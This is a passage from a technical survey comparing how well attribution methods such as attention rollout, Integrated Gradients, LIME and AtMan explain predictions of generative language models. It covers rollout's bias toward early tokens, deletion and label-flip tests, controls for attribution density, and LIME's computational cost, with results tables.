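| 2 | 0.235 | 0.405 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.497 | 0.374 | 0.130 |
| 12 | 0.939 | 0.059 | 0.002 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With two layers, "brilliant" ranks first, but with 12, "A" has 94% of the total. At each layer, the second and third tokens pass part of their share back to earlier tokens, while the first token has no earlier token to pass its share to. If the text were "Brilliant film overall" and the attention table stayed the same, "Brilliant" would rank first for the same reason.

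Dropping the first token before the test makes sense when it is only a start-of-text marker, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Later tokens tend to spread their attention over more predecessors, so they lose their share faster and the remaining ranking still favours early positions. In the example, "film" starts with twice the score of "brilliant" but ends up far behind it.

Real attention tables differ from layer to layer, but *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that causal attention converges on the first token exponentially fast as layers are added. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), that proof covers attention without residual connections. In the example, residual connections slow the convergence but don't prevent it. The 2026 paper also reports that rollout matches gradients and the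 effects of blanking out tokens much better when it models the residual connections carefully instead of giving them a fixed share. But its rollouts are averages over many texts, so they describe a model's general preference for certain positions and don't explain single predictions.

#### AtMan and later results

In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) were early to try rollout on a generative model. To adapt it, they added the model's answer to the end of the prompt and traced attention back from the answer's tokens only. Their own method, AtMan, weakens attention to one token at a time, in every layer, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes.

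On SQuAD, with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 49.5 for Integrated Gradients and 73.7 for AtMan. Precision here is the percentage of the total score that falls on the words annotators marked as the answer, so it measures plausibility, although the model does need to find those words in this task. The marked answers average 3.4 tokens in passages of about 153, so giving every token the same score would result in a precision of about 2. Rollout found some of the right words but put most of its score on others.

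Deiseroth and colleagues also saw rollout concentrate on the last two patches of images, and suggested the causal mask as a possible cause. The mask alone should favour the first position, so something else in the trained model probably contributed.

Jantsch and colleagues ran a deletion test on Llama 3.1 8B, removing tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros. They measured the area under the curve for the correct answer's probability, once with the top-ranked tokens removed and once with only those tokens kept. The table gives the area with those tokens kept minus the area with them removed, so higher is better. The Known 1000 dataset contains factual sentences to complete, such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of".

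| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Rollout did worse than both Integrated Gradients and raw attention, as it usually did on encoders, and on Known 1000 it also did worse than random order. Random order should score close to zero, but it scored 8.6 on Known 1000, which suggests that scores on these very short prompts depend partly on chance or on which steps the test includes. On IMDB, removing the tokens that rollout ranked highest did slightly less damage than removing random ones, and rollout's advantage over random order came entirely from the test that kept those tokens.

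### Dense and sparse attributions

In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods on six generative models. They used Zhao and Aletras's soft metrics, which partly erase each token according to its attribution score. The table gives the average log ratio of each method's result on these metrics to that of random attributions, so zero means no better than random. In LongRA, the model has to produce a word related to one earlier in the text, and in WikiBio it has to continue a Wikipedia article.

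| Method | Known 1000 | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Attention rollout | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The methods rank in a similar order to the one on encoders, but there are two reasons for caution. On LongRA, eight of the nine existing methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, for two Gemma models of different sizes. This is probably a copying error, though Integrated Gradients stays well ahead even without those columns. The larger problem is that soft metrics erase different amounts of text for different methods.

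Dense attributions give most tokens sizeable scores, while sparse ones give a few tokens high scores and many tokens scores near zero. Under soft sufficiency, a dense attribution keeps more of the text and so preserves more of the prediction, whether or not it scores the right words highly. A rollout with nearly all its weight on the first token would keep little of the remaining text.

Huang and Chan measured the effect on IMDB reviews with Llama. On average, random scores kept the equivalent of 80 words, Integrated Gradients 18 and last-layer attention 17. Random scores therefore had the best soft sufficiency of the three, at 0.132, against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients and 0.052 for attention.

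Their control raises every score in an attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_N^α) / N = π

In the earlier example, one attribution has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other has 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For a target of 50%, the first needs α = 2.56, which turns its scores into 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27. The second needs α = 0.48, which gives 0.64, 0.56, 0.46 and 0.33. The rankings are unchanged, and both attributions now keep half the text. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and measure the area under the resulting curve.

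With the control, Integrated Gradients and attention both beat random scores on soft sufficiency for all five datasets, with both Llama and Mistral, so random scores had won earlier because of how much text they kept. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores beat Integrated Gradients in five of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and beat attention in three, even with the control.

This control is necessary for a test that removes every token above a threshold, like one of Qureshi and colleagues', but not for an ordinary deletion curve, which removes the same number of tokens for every method at each step.

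### Label flips in place of probabilities

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on IMDB, SST-2 and BoolQ. They removed or added tokens in 20 steps of 5% and recorded the share of texts whose label differed from the original at each step. Scores on this measure read in the opposite direction from usual. A good ranking makes labels flip early during deletion, so a larger area under the curve is better, and restores them early during insertion, so a smaller area is better. "Attention" in the table means the last layer's raw weights, not rollout.

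| Model | Test | Method | IMDB | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Deletion (higher is better) | Attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| | | Integrated Gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| | | Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |
| Llama | Insertion (lower is better) | Attention | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.189 |
| | | Integrated Gradients | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.114 |
| | | Random | 0.172 | 0.258 | 0.209 |
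| Mistral | Deletion (higher is better) | Attention | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| | | Integrated Gradients | 0.173 | 0.301 | 0.281 |
| | | Random | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |
| Mistral | Insertion (lower is better) | Attention | 0.086 | 0.186 | 0.156 |
| | | Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| | | Random | 0.185 | 0.265 | 0.223 |

Attention beats Integrated Gradients on both sentiment datasets, in both tests and with both models, whereas on encoders Integrated Gradients had the advantage over raw attention. Integrated Gradients still leads on BoolQ, where the model has to find the relevant part of a passage, though by only 0.003 for deletion with Mistral.

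Integrated Gradients has deletion scores below random on IMDB with both models, but its insertion scores are clearly better than random. Redundant evidence in long reviews could explain the difference, since a few top words may restore the label even if deleting them doesn't change it. Huang and Chan used only 16 steps for Integrated Gradients, so a more accurate version might do better.

Counting label flips makes the results less dependent on the model's confidence, but it ignores every change that leaves the label the same. The number of possible flips is also limited. Once the whole review is deleted, every prompt is the same, so the model should always give the same answer. Huang and Chan used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so only about half of the labels can differ from the original at the last step. A deletion score of 0.35 is therefore better than it would be if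 every label could flip.

### The cost of LIME

Neither Huang and Chan nor Jantsch and colleagues tested LIME. Deiseroth and colleagues ruled it out because they estimated it would need several hundred thousand runs of the model. Even LIME's default of 5,000 runs takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of parameters.

Huang and Chan computed attention scores in 0.31 seconds per IMDB review with the eight-billion-parameter Llama, and Integrated Gradients in 6.45 seconds. Attention scores need little more than one run of the model, so 5,000 runs would take roughly 26 minutes per review. Explaining all 2,000 of their IMDB reviews would take about 36 days on one graphics card, although processing several copies at once would shorten this.

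LIME takes much less computation on short prompts. The LeBron James sentence has seven words before the answer, so there are only 128 ways to keep or delete them, and LIME could try them all. Much of the existing evidence on LIME with generative models comes from short prompts like this. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) included LIME in tests of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and normalised AOPC that re-scored a fixed response. They used only seven prompts and six models, each with under two billion parameters.

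For long texts, a tester can score chunks instead of words. Deiseroth and colleagues did this with AtMan by splitting a document at commas, full stops, line breaks and the word "and", then suppressing one chunk at a time. This takes one run per chunk, whereas AtMan normally needs one run per token.

The same change would help LIME. In the earlier rough calculation for a review of 150 distinct words, the standard error with 5,000 copies was more than twice the average effect of a word. If the review were split into 15 chunks, the average effect would be 0.03 and the standard error with 500 copies would be about 0.025. LIME would therefore rank the chunks more reliably than it ranked the words, with a tenth of the computation. The tester would no longer have a ranking of the words within each chunk, and the deletion test would have to remove whole chunks for every method to keep the comparison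 fair.
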